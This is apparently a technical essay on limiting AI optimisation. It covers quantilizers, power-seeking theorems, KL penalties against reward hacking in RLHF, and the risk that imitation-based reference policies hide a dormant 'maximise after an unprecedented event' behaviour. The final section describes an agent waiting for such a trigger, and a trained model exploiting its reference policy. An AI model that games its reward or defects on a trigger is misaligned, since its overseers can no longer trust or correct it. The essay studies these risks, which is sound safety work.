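Most of the safety comes from the criterion the robot uses for its free choice. If B is true, the robot that prefers to leave no tracks has an expected regret of about 0.6. A robot with the same range that preferred to cross would do so 60% of the time and stop otherwise, with an expected regret of 7.8. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, such as staying close to a default policy and avoiding situations in which a malfunctioning agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, because that could also have unintended consequences.

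The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the acceptable range if the environment is finite, the agent knows the environment, and it never returns to an earlier situation. The totals from a single run can still fall outside that range. The guarantee applies to the measurements, which may not match what the user values.

### Keeping options open

One hope for restrained agents is that they won't try to gain control over people or resources to achieve their goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that giving up maximisation isn't enough to ensure this. Power here roughly means the ability to bring about many different outcomes.

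In one example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and then reach either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer that requires a utility of at least 3 picks at random among the outcomes that qualify. In two of the six possible orders, only the two pieces of fruit qualify, so Pac-Man survives. In the other four, death and one piece of fruit qualify, so he survives half the time. Survival is therefore at least as likely as death in every order.

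The theorem compares a small set of options with a larger one that contains n copies of it, each made by swapping outcomes. Of all the ways to rearrange any utility function's values among the outcomes, at least n times as many make the agent favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. This holds for maximisers, satisficers, quantilizers and Boltzmann-rational agents, provided that the number of options is finite and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. For quantilizers, the base distribution must also give every option the same probability.

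These conditions weaken the result as an objection to quantilizing. Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time, as often as an agent that picks one of the three outcomes blindly. Turner and Tadepalli include blind choice among their examples. The agent tends to survive because more of the outcomes involve survival, so the tendency doesn't show that the agent is striving for anything.

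A base distribution taken from people wouldn't give every option the same probability. If people almost never seize control of resources or build a maximiser, a quantilizer can do either at most 1/q times as often as people do. The theorem is more worrying for a designer who has no such distribution and treats all plans as equally likely.

Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

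### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The penalty that usually keeps a language model close to its reference model is a similar restraint. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training objective, in which π_ref is the reference policy:

choose π to maximise average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

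π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a) ÷ τ)

where r(a) is the reward for action a. If the base distribution on the lawn is the reference policy and τ is 5, the robot crosses 16% of the time, goes round 60% and stops 24%.

This looks much like quantilizing, but it responds differently to a large error in the scores. Suppose a fault raises the score for crossing from 8 to 100. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 still crosses 20% of the time, because crossing was already ranked first, while the robot with the penalty crosses almost every time. A large enough error in the reward can outweigh any penalty of this kind, as long as the reference policy gives the action some probability.

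Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. They show that training with the penalty approximates a Bayesian update of the original model, whereas maximising reward without it makes the model's outputs lose most of their variety.

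The formula doesn't fully predict the results of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. In theory, n rounds of this have the same effect as one round with the penalty strength divided by n. In the experiments, the reward model's score matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements.

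The penalty has a drawback similar to that of quantilizing. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) finds that training can leave high-reward answers unexplored if the reference policy rarely produces them. Penalising divergence from both the original model and the current one gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence. Wang and colleagues call the penalty a last-resort hedge, since it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. They also note that some recent large-scale training omits it, including work on reasoning where fixed rules determine the reward.

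### Penalising changes in where the agent ends up

In tasks with many steps, small changes in the probability of each action can take an agent into very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. In every environment tested, this produced better true performance than penalising changes in action probabilities.

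Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar penalty from maximin. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the score under the reference policy, and plan for the worst reward function that fits. They first rescale the score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If m is the new policy's average rescaled score, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

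r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

The term χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. For a single decision, it is the sum of π(a)² ÷ π_ref(a), minus 1. With r = 0.8 and the base distribution as the reference, the lawn robot has these guarantees:

| Policy | Guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of the true reward |
|---|---|
| Always cross | −0.41 |
| Always go round | 0.08 |
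| Cross 20%, go round 80% | 0.61 |

The quantilizer's mixture does well because it raises the score without moving far from the reference policy. In five simulated environments, the maximin method performed better in the worst case than the earlier penalty. Liu and colleagues also report higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

The guarantee doesn't cover B, the possibility that matters most in the lawn example. If B is true, the robot's scores have a correlation of about −0.59 with the true values under the base distribution, so B isn't in the adversary's set. The quantilizer's limit still holds if B is true, because it doesn't require the scores to be at all accurate.

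### When the reference policy is an imitation

Quantilizers and penalties both depend on a trustworthy base, which in practice is often a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitation can be much less safe than the people. Suppose the owner would never cross the lawn, but a cautious imitator gives crossing a probability of 1% because it hasn't seen enough to rule it out. A robot penalised for departing from the imitator could then cross 1% of the time without penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cross every time if crossing had the highest score.

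More data may not solve this. Any computer program that predicts the person can be altered by adding an instruction to start maximising reward after some event that has never happened. No past evidence distinguishes the altered program from the original, as with the two world-models in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem. A Bayesian imitator that gives shorter programs more weight must still give the altered one some. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight.

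An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward, and its total penalty will be only about 20 bits, however long the record of safe behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for ideal Bayesian imitators, and add that simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

Current language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators. But when Cohen and colleagues trained one with a penalty for diverging from its original version, it exploited the original's tendency to give simple behaviour more than a negligible probability. They describe the result as bad, though not catastrophic.
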